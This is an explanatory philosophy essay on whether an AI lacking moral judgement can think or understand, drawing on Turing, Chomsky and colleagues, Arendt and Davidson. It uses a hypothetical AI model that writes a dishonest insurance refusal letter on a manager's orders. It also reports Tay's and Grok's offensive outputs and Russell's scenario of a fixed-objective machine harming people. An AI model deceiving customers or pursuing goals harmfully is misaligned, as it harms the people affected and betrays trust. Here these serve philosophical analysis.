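# Can an AI system that cannot tell right from wrong think or understand?

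## The question and three meanings of "right from wrong"

The philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI) asks whether a machine can think or understand, or can only produce the outputs that a thinking being would. Some philosophers and scientists hold that a system that cannot tell right from wrong does not think, however well it performs. Others hold that a system shows understanding when it corrects itself through feedback and answers coherently, whatever its morals. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are new cases in this dispute because they write fluently about nearly everything, including ethics. It is also an open question whether they can tell right from wrong, and the answer may depend on what the phrase means. A teacher marking sums, a judge passing sentence and a shopper choosing between two coats each tell right from wrong in a different sense.

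### Turing's list

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether a digital computer could do well in a particular game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing thought a computer could do well, and he considered nine objections. One of them collects claims of the form "you will never be able to make a machine do X". His examples of X include "tell right from wrong", along with being kind, having a sense of humour, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

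Turing's general answer is that people rarely support such claims with argument. They have seen thousands of machines, most of them ugly and good for one narrow purpose, and they conclude that all machines must be like that. He also suspects that many of the claims restate a complaint about consciousness, because when someone describes a method by which a machine might do X, the critic finds it too mechanical to count. He then replies to the claims that a machine cannot enjoy strawberries, make mistakes, think about itself or behave in varied ways, and he takes up novelty under a separate objection. He does not reply specifically to the claim that a machine cannot tell right from wrong.

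The general answer explains why people might wrongly doubt that a machine *could* tell right from wrong, but not whether a machine that couldn't would therefore fail to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* raises a similar question when it asks whether intelligent creatures from elsewhere in the universe would need the abilities on the list. Requiring them to enjoy strawberries or make a human being fall in love looks like chauvinism. Whether the same is true of requiring them to tell right from wrong depends on what the phrase means.

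### Three readings of one letter

A pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen. Her insurance policy covers burst pipes, and she makes a claim. A manager at the insurance company tells an AI assistant to write a letter refusing the claim. The assistant writes a polite letter that includes the sentence "Your policy excludes damage from burst pipes."

The sentence is false. An assistant that can read the policy and still cannot detect this fails at judgement of correctness, the ability to tell a true or valid answer from a false or invalid one. Finding a mistake in a sum or a bad step in a proof takes the same ability.

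Suppose instead that the assistant can tell that the sentence is false but does not grasp that sending the letter is dishonest. It then lacks moral judgement, the ability to tell what ought to be done from what ought not to be done. If the manager replaced the false sentence with "We have decided not to pay your claim," the sentences in the letter might all be true. Judgement of correctness, applied line by line, would then find no error, but the company would still be cheating the customer.

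Evaluation is wider than either, because it means ranking things as better or worse by any standard, moral or not. An assistant that ranks letters by politeness or by money saved is evaluating. The debate here is less about the standard than about whether the rankings are consistent. Suppose the manager asks whether to refuse the claim or pay it, and the assistant favours paying. The manager then describes the same two options as "protecting the company's reserves" and "approving a payout", and the assistant favours refusing, though no fact has changed. If all its choices flip like this, it is hard to say that the assistant prefers anything. A similar problem arises when rankings are circular. An assistant that ranks refusal above part payment, part payment above full payment, and full payment above refusal has no best option. Evaluation is coherent when its rankings are free of such contradictions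 and circles.

A person or an AI system can have one of these abilities and lack another. An assistant that always ranks the cheapest letter first evaluates coherently, but it cheats customers whenever cheating is cheapest. A conscientious clerk who misreads the policy gets the facts wrong despite having sound moral judgement. The abilities are still partly linked, since someone who cannot tell what the policy covers will often miss that a refusal is dishonest. Even so, failure at one of the three is only weak evidence of failure at the others.

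The assistant in this story would today be a language model, an AI system that developers train to predict text. Language models are neural networks, which Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes as deeply nested mathematical functions with millions or even trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how input becomes output. Training starts from a huge body of text, cut into words and pieces of words. At each point the network gives a probability to every possible next piece, and the training program checks this against the piece that actually follows. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the actual piece: about 2.3 if *p* was 0.1, about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the text. Usually, people, other models or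 automatic checkers then rate the model's answers, and the program adjusts the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. To write a letter, the finished model picks a next piece, adds it to the text and predicts again. The prediction penalty depends on how probable the network considered the actual text, whether or not that text is false or dishonest, and the later training favours whatever the raters or checkers reward. We need evidence to establish how much judgement of any kind a model acquires through this training.

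### Being wrong about something

Turing answered the charge that machines cannot make mistakes by separating two kinds of error. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion can arise only when the machine's output has a meaning. His examples of errors of conclusion are a machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1" and one that generalises from past cases and so must sometimes reach a false result.

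If a server fails and the refusal letter breaks off in the middle of a word, the system has malfunctioned, but the fragment need not be wrong *about* anything. When the assistant writes "Your policy excludes damage from burst pipes", every chip may have worked perfectly and the network may have computed exactly what its parameters specify. The sentence is still wrong, because it is about the policy, and the policy covers burst pipes. An output can be wrong in this way only if it is about something.

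Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. Turing's account leaves open who or what supplies it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* gives an example from the computer scientist John McCarthy. If someone holds dry ice next to a thermostat's sensor, the thermostat will register the room as colder than it is and "mistakenly" turn on the furnace. As a switch that closes when its sensor gets cold, the device is working correctly. It has made a mistake only if somebody treats the state of the switch as standing for the temperature of the room. Similarly, an out-of-date railway timetable is wrong about trains only because people use it to represent them, and nobody thinks the timetable understands trains.

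So a system can make what its readers consider errors of conclusion while having no judgement of correctness. Such judgement would require some ability to tell its errors from its successes. Some philosophers also require that the error matter to the system itself.

### What the disputants mean by thinking and understanding

Turing declined to define thinking. He wrote that looking for its meaning in common usage would amount to settling the question by opinion poll. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* notes that he again refused to define it in a 1952 BBC broadcast, and gives this as one reason to reject the common reading of his imitation game as a definition of intelligence.

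Most later writers do have a meaning in mind, but their meanings vary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats intelligence as the capacity to think extensively and well, where thinking well centrally involves apt concepts, true representation and correct reasoning. These are standards of correctness rather than morality. Nguyen's list of commonly acknowledged features of intelligence includes learning, planning, reasoning and efficiency, but not moral judgement.

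In *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull set a different standard. They call intelligence the means by which people solve problems, but reserve the word "thinking" for causal explanation. Saying that an apple fell is description, and expecting it to fall is prediction. Saying that it would not have fallen but for gravity is causal explanation. *Chomsky on ChatGPT*, a post on the web forum LessWrong that quotes this passage, replies that anyone who has spent time with ChatGPT knows it can give causal explanations. *Two linguistics professors & an AI company head walk into a bar…*, a commentary on the essay, points out its further requirement that true intelligence is also "capable of moral thinking". A system could therefore give causal explanations and still lack true intelligence by the essay's standard.

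An older usage ties thinking to inner experience. *Can Machines Think*, an early reply to Turing, takes "machine" to mean something without intelligence or consciousness, so "machines can think" sounds absurd before anyone has examined a machine. On that usage, a machine would not count as thinking however much moral skill it had.

Understanding is usually understanding of something, such as a policy, a language, or why a letter is dishonest. Nguyen traces many disagreements about understanding to different ideas of what it is. Behaviourists equate it with competent performance, so they would check whether the assistant answers questions about the policy correctly. Functionalists would ask whether the assistant's internal states play the right role, for instance whether something inside it represents the terms of the policy and affects what it writes. Others require grounding, a connection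 between words and the world through perception or action, and would doubt that a system that has only processed text knows what a burst pipe is.

Understanding also comes in degrees, and Nguyen stresses that it can be uneven in machines. AI systems have solved research-level mathematics problems but have also wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. A system's understanding of one subject, such as mathematics, may therefore be a poor guide to its understanding of another, such as morality.

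Most of these uses share a minimal meaning. Thinking involves states that are about something and that play a role in reasoning. Understanding involves grasping a subject well enough to handle new cases correctly. The disagreement is over what else thinking and understanding require.

### Necessary, sufficient, or merely evidence

A necessary condition for something is one that it cannot exist without. Having a policy is necessary for a valid insurance claim, but it doesn't guarantee one, because the loss may fall outside the policy's terms. A sufficient condition for something is one that guarantees it. A binding court order to pay is sufficient for an insurer to owe money, but not necessary, because insurers also owe money on many claims that never reach a court.

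"A system that cannot tell right from wrong does not think" makes telling right from wrong a necessary condition for thought, so a single being that thinks without this ability would refute it. "A system that corrects itself and answers coherently understands" states a sufficient condition. A system that does both but understands nothing would refute that claim. Refuting either claim does not establish the other, because both could be false. Thought might not require moral judgement, and self-correction and coherence might not be enough for understanding.

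A weaker relation is that of evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Turing's game as a test that can show a machine is intelligent if it passes, but cannot show that it isn't if it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats success as raising the probability of intelligence, more so over many long runs with expert players. The Stanford article also mentions a machine that refuses, on moral grounds, to lie or pretend. Such a machine would lose as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine. Turing's candidate would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to pass as human. A machine with excellent moral judgement could therefore do poorly in this game, since doing well requires a readiness to deceive.

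Evidence about right and wrong needs similar care, because one dishonest letter can have several causes. The assistant may be unable to recognise dishonesty, however the question is put. It may be able to recognise dishonesty but not do so while drafting, in which case it writes the letter when told to but answers correctly when asked whether the letter would cheat the customer. Or it may recognise the dishonesty while drafting but not care, so the recognition doesn't change what it does. A direct question can help distinguish a missing ability from an unused one. Indifference shows up only in conduct, and even there it is easy to confuse with obedience to the manager.

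Chomsky and colleagues accuse ChatGPT of "moral indifference born of unintelligence". They claim both that ChatGPT does not care about right and wrong and that this is because it lacks intelligence. The two claims need separate support, because a highly intelligent swindler is morally indifferent too.

### Which reading each position needs

Chomsky and colleagues argue that real intelligence includes moral judgement. Their view depends on the moral reading and makes moral judgement a necessary condition for intelligence. The philosopher Donald Davidson argues that a thinker must have largely coherent values. This is also a necessary condition, but it concerns evaluation in general, and an assistant that consistently ranked profit above honesty would not fail it for incoherence. Some philosophers hold that understanding requires caring about being wrong. They start from judgement of correctness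 and add that the thinker must have a stake in the outcome.

The more permissive positions also require judgement of correctness. On one of them, correction through feedback can amount to understanding. Turing's proposal to teach a machine by reward and punishment is a precursor of this idea. The errors corrected may have no moral content, such as a wrong sum or a missed target. On the other, coherent answers are enough if they hold up under questioning, as in Turing's imagined oral examination of a machine about its own sonnet. The questions may be about ethics, but a system can answer those well and still act badly.

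## The view that real intelligence includes moral judgement

Chomsky and colleagues devote most of their essay to language and science. The argument about morality takes up a few paragraphs near the end, and the authors run its steps together. Separated out, it goes roughly like this:

1. An intelligent being is creative. It comes up with explanations that go beyond what it has observed.
2. Creativity needs constraint. A mind that could not reject bad ideas would have no reason to prefer one idea to another.
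3. Moral principles are one of the constraints that intelligence needs. They determine what ought and ought not to be, and an intelligent being can also criticise the principles themselves.
4. A system without moral principles will either endorse anything, ethical or not, or commit itself to nothing.
5. ChatGPT and similar programs cannot reason from moral principles, and they fail in these two ways.
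6. So ChatGPT and similar programs lack real intelligence.

"The False Promise of ChatGPT" calls the two failures overgenerating and undergenerating. Its example of overgenerating is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that posted racist and misogynistic messages after internet trolls fed it such material. Its example of undergenerating is ChatGPT, whose programmers, according to the essay, avoided a repeat of Tay by stopping it from contributing anything new to controversial discussions.

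Premise 2 is plausible, because a scientist who could invent theories but never reject one would explain nothing. To reject theories, she needs to judge whether they are correct. Premise 3 adds a moral constraint, but the essay does little to support it beyond stating that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking. A geologist with no views about whether lying is wrong can still distinguish a good explanation of a rock formation from a bad one.

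Premise 4 looks false as it stands. An insurance assistant that always picks the cheapest letter has no moral principles, yet it neither endorses every letter nor refuses to choose. A defender of the premise could reply that the assistant isn't intelligent, because it follows a fixed rule that it cannot criticise. That is a reasonable objection, but it is about rigidity. If the assistant could revise its rule, say because cheap letters lead to expensive lawsuits, it would meet the objection without acquiring any morals.

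Premise 3 requires an intelligent being to be capable of telling right from wrong, but not to behave well. A swindler who understands that swindling is wrong is therefore not a counterexample. A counterexample would have to be a being that thinks but lacks this capacity, which is why philosophers argue about psychopaths and about the amoralist, a person who is unmoved by morality.

### The Mars exchange

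The evidence for premise 5 comes mainly from a conversation between Watumull and ChatGPT. He asked whether it would be moral to terraform Mars, which means making the planet habitable for people. ChatGPT's answer gave a case for (a new home for humans and other life), a case against (the wrongness of altering the planet's natural state), and the conclusion that it depends on one's perspective. Watumull then asked for ChatGPT's own perspective. Its reply stated that an AI has none and listed more considerations on each side.

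When he asked why an AI can't have a perspective, ChatGPT answered that it was a machine learning model without consciousness or personal experiences, though it could "understand and interpret language". He then asked whether it is moral to consult an amoral AI about moral decisions, and ChatGPT again summarized both sides. When he asked whether its moral indifference was immoral, it answered that it had no moral beliefs and so could be neither moral nor immoral. It added that lacking moral beliefs doesn't necessarily mean being indifferent, and that the humans who design, train and use AI are responsible for aligning it with their principles.

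"The False Promise of ChatGPT" calls this "something like the banality of evil". It argues that ChatGPT strings together the usual arguments like a very powerful autocomplete, won't take a position, claims to lack intelligence, and ends with the excuse that it was just following orders.

The transcript supports only part of this. ChatGPT did decline to take a stand on Mars, but it denied having consciousness, experience and opinions, not intelligence. The charge about following orders is also hard to reconcile with premise 5. That excuse is disgraceful from a person because a person could have judged the orders and refused. If ChatGPT cannot make moral judgements, it is accurate to say that its makers and users are responsible.

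The choice of question matters too. Thoughtful people disagree about terraforming Mars, and a careful ethics teacher might give her students much the same survey without sharing her own opinion. A question whose answer almost nobody disputes, such as whether an insurer may lie to a customer about what her policy covers, would have been a better test.

### A restricted product

The bigger problem is that ChatGPT's evasive answers may reflect its training rather than an inability to reason about ethics. "The False Promise of ChatGPT" itself says that the system "was crudely restricted by its programmers". If it was, we should expect evasive answers whether or not the underlying model could reason about ethics. If the people who rated its answers during training preferred balanced surveys and denials of personal opinion, the network would come to produce those, even if it could also have produced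 a well-argued verdict. Training could also have produced the sentence "I do not have moral beliefs" whether or not it was true, so we shouldn't treat it as an admission.

The authors think the programmers had to restrict ChatGPT because it could not reason from moral principles, so they could reply that the restriction is itself a sign that it lacks this ability. But companies also restrict people whose moral judgement they don't doubt. An insurer may forbid its call-centre staff to discuss abortion with customers just to avoid offending anyone. The essay mentions a similar motive when it says that ChatGPT has to be acceptable to most of its users.

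To separate inability from restriction, a researcher would have to vary the restriction while keeping the model the same, for instance by testing a version from before the later training. A simpler check is to ask ChatGPT about other moral questions. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against, so even in the period of the essay it did not refuse to take a stand on every moral question. Giving both verdicts is close to what the essay calls overgenerating, but the answers do suggest that the Mars answers are a poor guide to what the model could produce. Even firm verdicts would not settle whether a model can tell right from wrong, because it might only be repeating what it has read, a possibility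 that tests of moral competence try to rule out.

### What became of the predictions

Later models have cast doubt on two of the essay's claims about language. The first is that a machine learning program may well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. The sentence actually means that nobody can reason with John. The essay reports no test of the sentence on ChatGPT. Current language models ordinarily read it correctly and can explain how it differs from "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill".

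The second claim is that these programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with "equal facility". Kallini and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by training small models from scratch on English and on distorted versions of it, some with scrambled word order and some with grammatical rules that depend on counting words. The models learned the distorted versions less well, which counts against the claim, at least for these models and distortions. The result doesn't show that the models learn grammar as children do, and it doesn't address the point about how little data a child needs.

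Developers can adjust a chatbot's refusal to take a stand. Current chatbots will often give an opinion on a question like the one about Mars if a user presses them, and when they hold back, it is often because the developer has asked them to. In its published constitution for its Claude models (2026), Anthropic asks them to be reticent about their opinions on divisive subjects, and allows them to decline to share a view while acknowledging that they have one. This makes the reticence a matter of policy, though it does not establish that the models have views.

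The authors' prediction that programmers would keep struggling to balance novelty against offence has held up better. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts after the company told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The episode resembles Tay's, but it is evidence of how hard such a system is to control, and a system can be hard to control for reasons other than an inability to think.

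### Arendt on thoughtlessness

The phrase "banality of evil" comes from Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who escaped Nazi Germany. She later reported on the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of millions of Jews to their deaths. *Ethics for Dark Times* (MacLeod, 2010) recounts that Arendt was surprised to find a follower who spoke in clichés and believed whatever he was told to believe, even when his beliefs contradicted one another. On the gallows he said he did not believe in life after death, then said goodbye in stock phrases from funeral speeches.

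Arendt did not at first draw a general conclusion about thought from Eichmann's trial. The legal philosopher David Luban points out her warning that the lesson of the trial was neither an explanation of the phenomenon nor a theory about it. She took up the general question later, in the lecture *Thinking and Moral Considerations* (1971), where she described Eichmann's failing as "not stupidity but a curious, quite authentic inability to think".

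The phrase "the banality of evil" is an odd fit for the 2023 essay, which traces ChatGPT's indifference to "unintelligence", because Arendt holds that highly intelligent people can be unable to think. She also uses "thinking" in an unusual sense, to mean a search for meaning, which she separates from the search for knowledge. Thinking in this sense interrupts whatever else a person is doing and never settles anything for good. She compares it to Penelope's veil, because each morning it undoes what it finished the night before. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Banality of Evil* adds that she distinguishes thinking from deducing, selecting and deciding. Chomsky and colleagues give the causal explanation of a falling apple as an example of thinking, but under Arendt's distinction it would mostly belong to the search for knowledge.

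She asks whether the activity of thinking, regardless of its subject or results, could be among the conditions that make people abstain from doing evil, or even "condition" them against it.

### Does thinking guarantee moral judgement?

The argument "This system has no moral judgement, so it does not think" is valid only if everything that thinks has moral judgement. Eichmann's case, as Arendt describes it, suggests that people who fail to think may fail to judge. That doesn't establish the premise, because other people might think a great deal and still judge badly or not at all.

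A tendency for thinking to prevent complicity would not be enough either. Suppose that half of a thousand people think in Arendt's sense, and that 10% of the thinkers and 40% of the others go along with an atrocity. That makes 50 thinkers and 200 non-thinkers. Thinkers are much less likely to go along in this example, but because one in five of the people who do is a thinker, complicity is only some evidence of thoughtlessness and far from proof.

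Arendt seems to claim only a tendency, and she does so cautiously. In the lecture she writes that *if* the ability to tell right from wrong has anything to do with the ability to think, then we must be able to demand thinking of every sane person, however educated or clever. She adds, in summarising her main propositions, that we cannot expect thinking to produce moral commandments or a final definition of good and evil. At the end she does say that thinking enables judging, and so the ability to tell right from wrong. But enabling judgement does not guarantee it, and MacLeod finds even this claim "thoroughly undefended" in the lecture. He cites Joseph Beatty's objection that if thinking yields no positive results, it has no necessary connection with respect for other people. MacLeod's own repair is that critical thinking makes a person impartial and that sound judgement needs impartiality.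 On that account, thinking supplies something that judgement needs, but other things might still be missing.

Some scholars read Arendt as making the stronger claim that thinking protects people against evil. *Mysteries of times of crisis* (2018) reads her this way, and argues that her own earlier history of totalitarianism undermines the claim.

The hardest case for Arendt's claim is Martin Heidegger, her former teacher, whom she regarded as a model of thoughtfulness and who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. In *Thinking, Conscience and Acting in Times of Crises*, Formosa defends her by distinguishing two ways of thinking. Critical thinkers test their ideas against other people's standpoints, while "professional" thinkers such as Heidegger reach conclusions alone and then announce them. On his account, only critical thinking conditions people against evil, and even that only makes evil less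 likely. This may rescue Arendt's claim, but it doesn't justify inferring a lack of thought from a lack of moral judgement, because Heidegger still counts as thinking.

Eichmann may be a second such case. The American Interest (2014), reviewing a book by Bettina Stangneth, quotes her conclusion from papers he left in Argentina that his words there were "consistent speech based on a complete system of thought". If she is right, Arendt's main example of thoughtlessness did think, and his thinking served mass murder. One could reply that he had monstrous moral judgement rather than none, but then his case no longer shows any link between lacking moral judgement and lacking thought.

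### Moral questions as part of general intelligence

A more modest claim is that a system that couldn't handle moral questions would fall short of *general* intelligence, just as it would if it couldn't handle geometry. General intelligence is supposed to cover more or less every kind of question people deal with, including moral ones.

In a newspaper column, *The illusion of thinking*, Lim (2025) gives an example that helps to motivate this view. An AI told to distribute scarce medical supplies efficiently might go by age and survival rates, while a human ethicist would also ask who has children to care for, or what dignity requires. Lim concludes that thinking in the human sense is moral navigation, and he cites as support Apple research in which the accuracy of AI models collapsed as problems became more complex. That support is weak, because failing at harder problems is a failure of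 correctness and could happen to a system with any morals or none. The medical example is better because it shows that moral questions arise in ordinary practical tasks, so a system that missed them would have a larger gap than one that knew no geometry.

Even so, the modest claim supports only the conclusion that a system without moral judgement is not fully general. Such a system might still think about other subjects.

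Sparks, in the prize-winning essay *Machines and Moral Judgment*, takes a close but slightly different position, that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to help across a wide range of tasks, needs moral judgement if it is to be *good*. In chess, a good move is one that makes winning more likely, and a programmer can write that down. No such definition works across all of life. Sparks borrows an argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a powerful machine pursuing any fixed objective can cause a disaster. A machine told to cure cancer might give people tumours to run more experiments. Russell's remedy is a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and learns them by watching us. Sparks objects that people have at various times preferred to keep others subservient because of their race or sex. A machine that had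 learned those preferences perfectly would still need to judge whether satisfying them was right.

It follows that an AGI without moral judgement would be dangerous, but not that it would be unintelligent, and Sparks doesn't say it would be. His argument even presupposes that such a machine could be very capable, since an incompetent one would be less of a worry.

Sparks also has a demanding standard for moral judgement, and his reasons clarify premise 3 of the 2023 essay. He thinks moral judgement requires stepping back from one's own motives and asking whether to act on them. Someone who treats every moral question as a calculation of total happiness, and never asks whether maximising happiness is right, does not meet this standard. Sparks doubts that a machine meets it by maximising a fixed reward or by learning to predict human verdicts, though he sees no reason to think it impossible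 for machines. Chomsky and colleagues similarly say that intelligence must subject its moral principles to criticism. But moral judgement becomes less plausible as a condition for thinking as the standard for it rises, because a person who never questions the happiness calculation is obviously thinking, even if she may be morally shallow by Sparks's standard.

### Moral agency and thought

The philosopher Martin Peterson's conclusion about AI sounds like that of Chomsky and colleagues. In Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025), he denies that AI can be a moral agent, meaning something that understands the difference between right and wrong and is accountable for what it does. His reason is that, although an AI system may produce the same decisions as a human, their "causal history" differs in important ways. He holds that AI lacks free will, so its developers or users are to blame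 when it causes harm. ChatGPT gave Watumull nearly the same answer, which the 2023 essay treated as a shabby excuse.

Peterson's claim is mainly about responsibility, but someone can think without being fully responsible for what they do. A four-year-old who breaks a window is thinking, though we don't hold her accountable as we would an adult. Thought doesn't seem to require free will either. If it turned out that no human had free will, we might have to rethink blame, but we wouldn't conclude that humans had never thought about anything.

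Causal history could still matter to thought in another way. If two students hand in the same correct proof but one copied it, we credit only the other with working it out, because of how she arrived at it. Someone might argue that an AI system's moral verdicts are like the copied proof. That would be an argument about thinking, but it would have to identify which feature of the causal history makes an answer count as copied. A lack of free will is not that feature, since the student who copied was as free as the one who didn't.

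Other philosophers also dispute Peterson's conclusion about agency. MINT Lab's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness* summarises Jen Semler's argument that moral agency rests on four capacities: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. She argues that a being could have all four without being conscious. Her account requires a moral agent to understand something about morality, but it does not imply that anything capable of understanding is a moral agent.

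## The view that a thinker must have largely coherent values

Donald Davidson (1917–2003), an American philosopher of mind and language, held that nothing can think unless its evaluations largely fit together and largely resemble those of anyone who could understand it. Chomsky and colleagues require moral judgement, but Davidson requires only "evaluations", which include wanting, preferring and cherishing things, such as ripe cheese, as well as holding an act to be right. He makes this argument in "Expressing Evaluations" (1984) and "The Objectivity of Values" (1995), both collected in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004).

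### Why thoughts come in bundles

Davidson starts with how we attribute thoughts to people. If we say that Anna believes there is a snake in the grass, she must also have many other beliefs, such as that snakes are animals and have no legs. Without them, we would have no reason to say that her belief was about a snake rather than a hosepipe. We also need to attribute desires to her to explain what she does. If she jumps back, we explain this by her belief that there is a snake and her desire not to be bitten. If she collected snakes, the same belief might have led her to step forward.

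The problem is hardest with a stranger whose language we don't know. Suppose he says a certain sentence whenever it rains. We would guess that the sentence means "it is raining", but that assumes he can tell when it is raining. If he were usually wrong about the weather, the sentence could mean almost anything. We need to know what he believes to work out what he means, and vice versa.

Davidson gets out of this circle with the principle of charity, the rule that to interpret a speaker we must find them largely right and consistent by our own standards. In later work he divided the principle in two, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in their introduction to Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017). Correspondence requires us to find the speaker's beliefs largely true, and coherence requires us to find the speaker largely rational. The two can conflict. A man who digs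 up his garden every night may look rational only if we suppose he falsely believes it contains treasure. Davidson thinks interpretation cannot begin without charity, so he doesn't regard it as a kindness or as one method among several.

### One price, several explanations

Belief and value raise a similar problem. Suppose Anna will pay at most £4 for a ticket that wins her a bottle of wine if it rains tomorrow. The bottle sells for £10. If she is weighing up the gamble sensibly, her top price is the probability she gives to rain, *p*, multiplied by what the bottle is worth to her, *v*:

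*p* × *v* = 4

If the bottle is worth £10 to her, she thinks rain is 40% likely. If she doesn't much like wine and the bottle is worth only £5 to her, she thinks rain is 80% likely. We can't work out which is right from the £4 alone.

Further choices can settle it. We offer her a choice between a ticket that wins the bottle if a coin lands heads and one that wins it if the coin lands tails. If she doesn't care which she gets, she presumably thinks heads and tails equally likely. Then we find out the most she would pay for the heads ticket. If she would pay £2.50, the bottle is worth £5 to her, and she must think rain 80% likely. If she would pay £5, the bottle is worth £10 to her, and she thinks rain 40% likely.

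This version assumes that every pound matters equally to Anna. In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to do without that assumption. He outlined a way to measure how strongly a person believes and wants things, using only their preferences between pairs of options. The method works only if those preferences are consistent in certain ways.

Ramsey's method also assumes that we know what the options are. With the stranger, we don't know which of his words means "rain", so we have to work out meanings as well as beliefs and values. Davidson therefore begins with facts about which of a speaker's sentences the speaker would rather have true, before anyone else knows what the sentences mean. He uses a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which each sentence has a desirability, *D*, which measures how welcome it would be to learn that the sentence is true. "It will snow tomorrow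 or it won't" is no news to anyone, so its desirability is zero. For any other sentence S, the good news and the bad news must balance once we weight them by probability, *P*:

*P*(S) × *D*(S) + *P*(not S) × *D*(not S) = 0

Davidson's example shows how a person's beliefs can be inferred from how desirable he finds different pieces of news. He might be no more pleased to learn that tomorrow will pass without a nuclear war than to learn that he will come across a quarter on the pavement, because he already takes the absence of war for granted. For illustration, let each have a desirability of 1. Learning that there *will* be a war would be dreadful, say −999, and the formula then gives "no war" a probability of 0.999. Learning that he won't find a quarter would hardly disappoint him, say −0.001, which gives finding one a probability of about 0.001.

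Davidson argues that an interpreter could use patterns like these to first identify the speaker's words for "not" and "and", then work out how strongly the speaker believes each sentence, and then match sentences to the world. If the speaker becomes nearly certain of a sentence in a downpour, and less certain of it when the rain is hard to see, the sentence probably means that it is raining. The procedure is meant to show that a pattern of preferences contains enough information to determine beliefs, desires and meanings together, not to describe how anyone learns a language. If a creature's preferences formed no pattern, we would have no basis for attributing any of the three to it.

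### From coherent values to shared values

So far the argument requires only that a thinker's preferences fit together. Davidson also thinks they must resemble the interpreter's, because the things that cause a person's wants also determine what those wants are for. To find out what you want, I have to pick out things we both respond to and assume they affect you roughly as they affect me. We can disagree about some things, but we must agree about enough for me to understand our differences.

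In the 1995 essay he applies this to moral disputes. Two people arguing about whether an act was brave really disagree only if they mean the same thing by "brave", which he thinks requires shared criteria for using the word. If one called every act of running away brave, we would suspect she meant something else. He therefore expects people who know all the non-evaluative facts and fully understand one another to agree on basic values. He says that the more we rely on a norm to understand people, the harder it is to make sense of disagreeing with them about it.

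The step from coherent to shared values looks weaker than the step before it. We worked out that the bottle was worth £5 to Anna without assuming that it would be worth £5 to us, or that we liked wine. We relied on the consistency of her choices and on assumptions about her beliefs, namely that she could see the coin and understood the ticket.

### What a cycle does

Suppose a shopper's preferences run in a circle, like the insurance assistant's ranking of refusal, part payment and full payment. She prefers coat A to coat B, B to C, and C to A. If numbers represented how much she values the coats, A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. A's number would then have to be higher than itself, which is impossible. Without a stable value for each coat, we couldn't use her choices among tickets for these coats to work out how likely she thinks rain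 is.

We may understand someone very well even if her preferences are circular. Suppose she is choosing between three coats. A is the warmest and costs £120, B is slightly less warm and costs £110, and C is less warm again and costs £100. She prefers A to B because £10 is too little to worry about, and B to C for the same reason, but she prefers C to A because £20 is worth saving. We know what she wants, what she believes about the coats, and how her preferences became circular. We can describe her mistake in this much detail because so many of her other attitudes make sense.

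Davidson holds that rationality comes in degrees, and that the less rational a thinker is, the less clearly we can say what has gone wrong. In several essays, he treats self-deception and acting against one's own better judgement as real failures in minds that are otherwise largely coherent. He explains these failures by proposing that a mind contains partly independent groups of beliefs and desires, each of which can be fairly coherent even when it clashes with another. He does not say how incoherent a mind can be and still count as thinking.

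A creature that chose at random between every pair of options could still look coherent. With three options there are eight possible patterns of choice, and only two of them are cycles, so the creature would look coherent three times out of four. With ten options there are 45 pairs, and the chance that random choices would produce a consistent ranking is about one in ten million. A handful of consistent choices is therefore very weak evidence that a creature values anything, while a consistent ranking of ten options nearly rules out random choice. Such a ranking doesn't establish thought, since a simple program that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet would be consistent too.

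An interpreter can also remove a cycle by describing the options more finely. Perhaps the shopper picks C over A only because she would feel extravagant buying the most expensive coat with the cheapest one beside it. Buying A when C is on offer is then a different option from buying A when B is on offer, and the cycle disappears. That may be the right account of her. But if we allowed a new distinction for every choice, we could make even the random creature look consistent. We can reasonably say that ascription has failed when such made-up distinctions are the only way left to find a pattern. One cycle, or even a fair number of them, is not enough to show that.

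### How much moral agreement follows

Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, grants Davidson's account of thought for the sake of argument and asks how much agreement about values it would guarantee. He thinks it guarantees agreement on a core of fairly formal values, such as being consistent and choosing means that suit one's ends, but leaves many moral questions open. Communists, liberals, libertarians and the Taliban all claim to believe in justice, but sharing the word, or even the concept, does little to settle what is just.

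Lillehammer mainly criticizes Davidson's appeal to shared criteria. If two people share the criteria for "fair", know all the non-evaluative facts, and still disagree about whether something is fair, it seems that one of them must be mistaken. Lillehammer finds three gaps in this reasoning. First, the criteria may themselves be evaluative. Whether it is right to pay someone a compliment may depend on whether it would do him good, and the non-evaluative facts may not settle that. Second, there may be several reasonable ways to extend a concept to a new kind of case. Third, people who understand a concept perfectly well may dispute its criteria.

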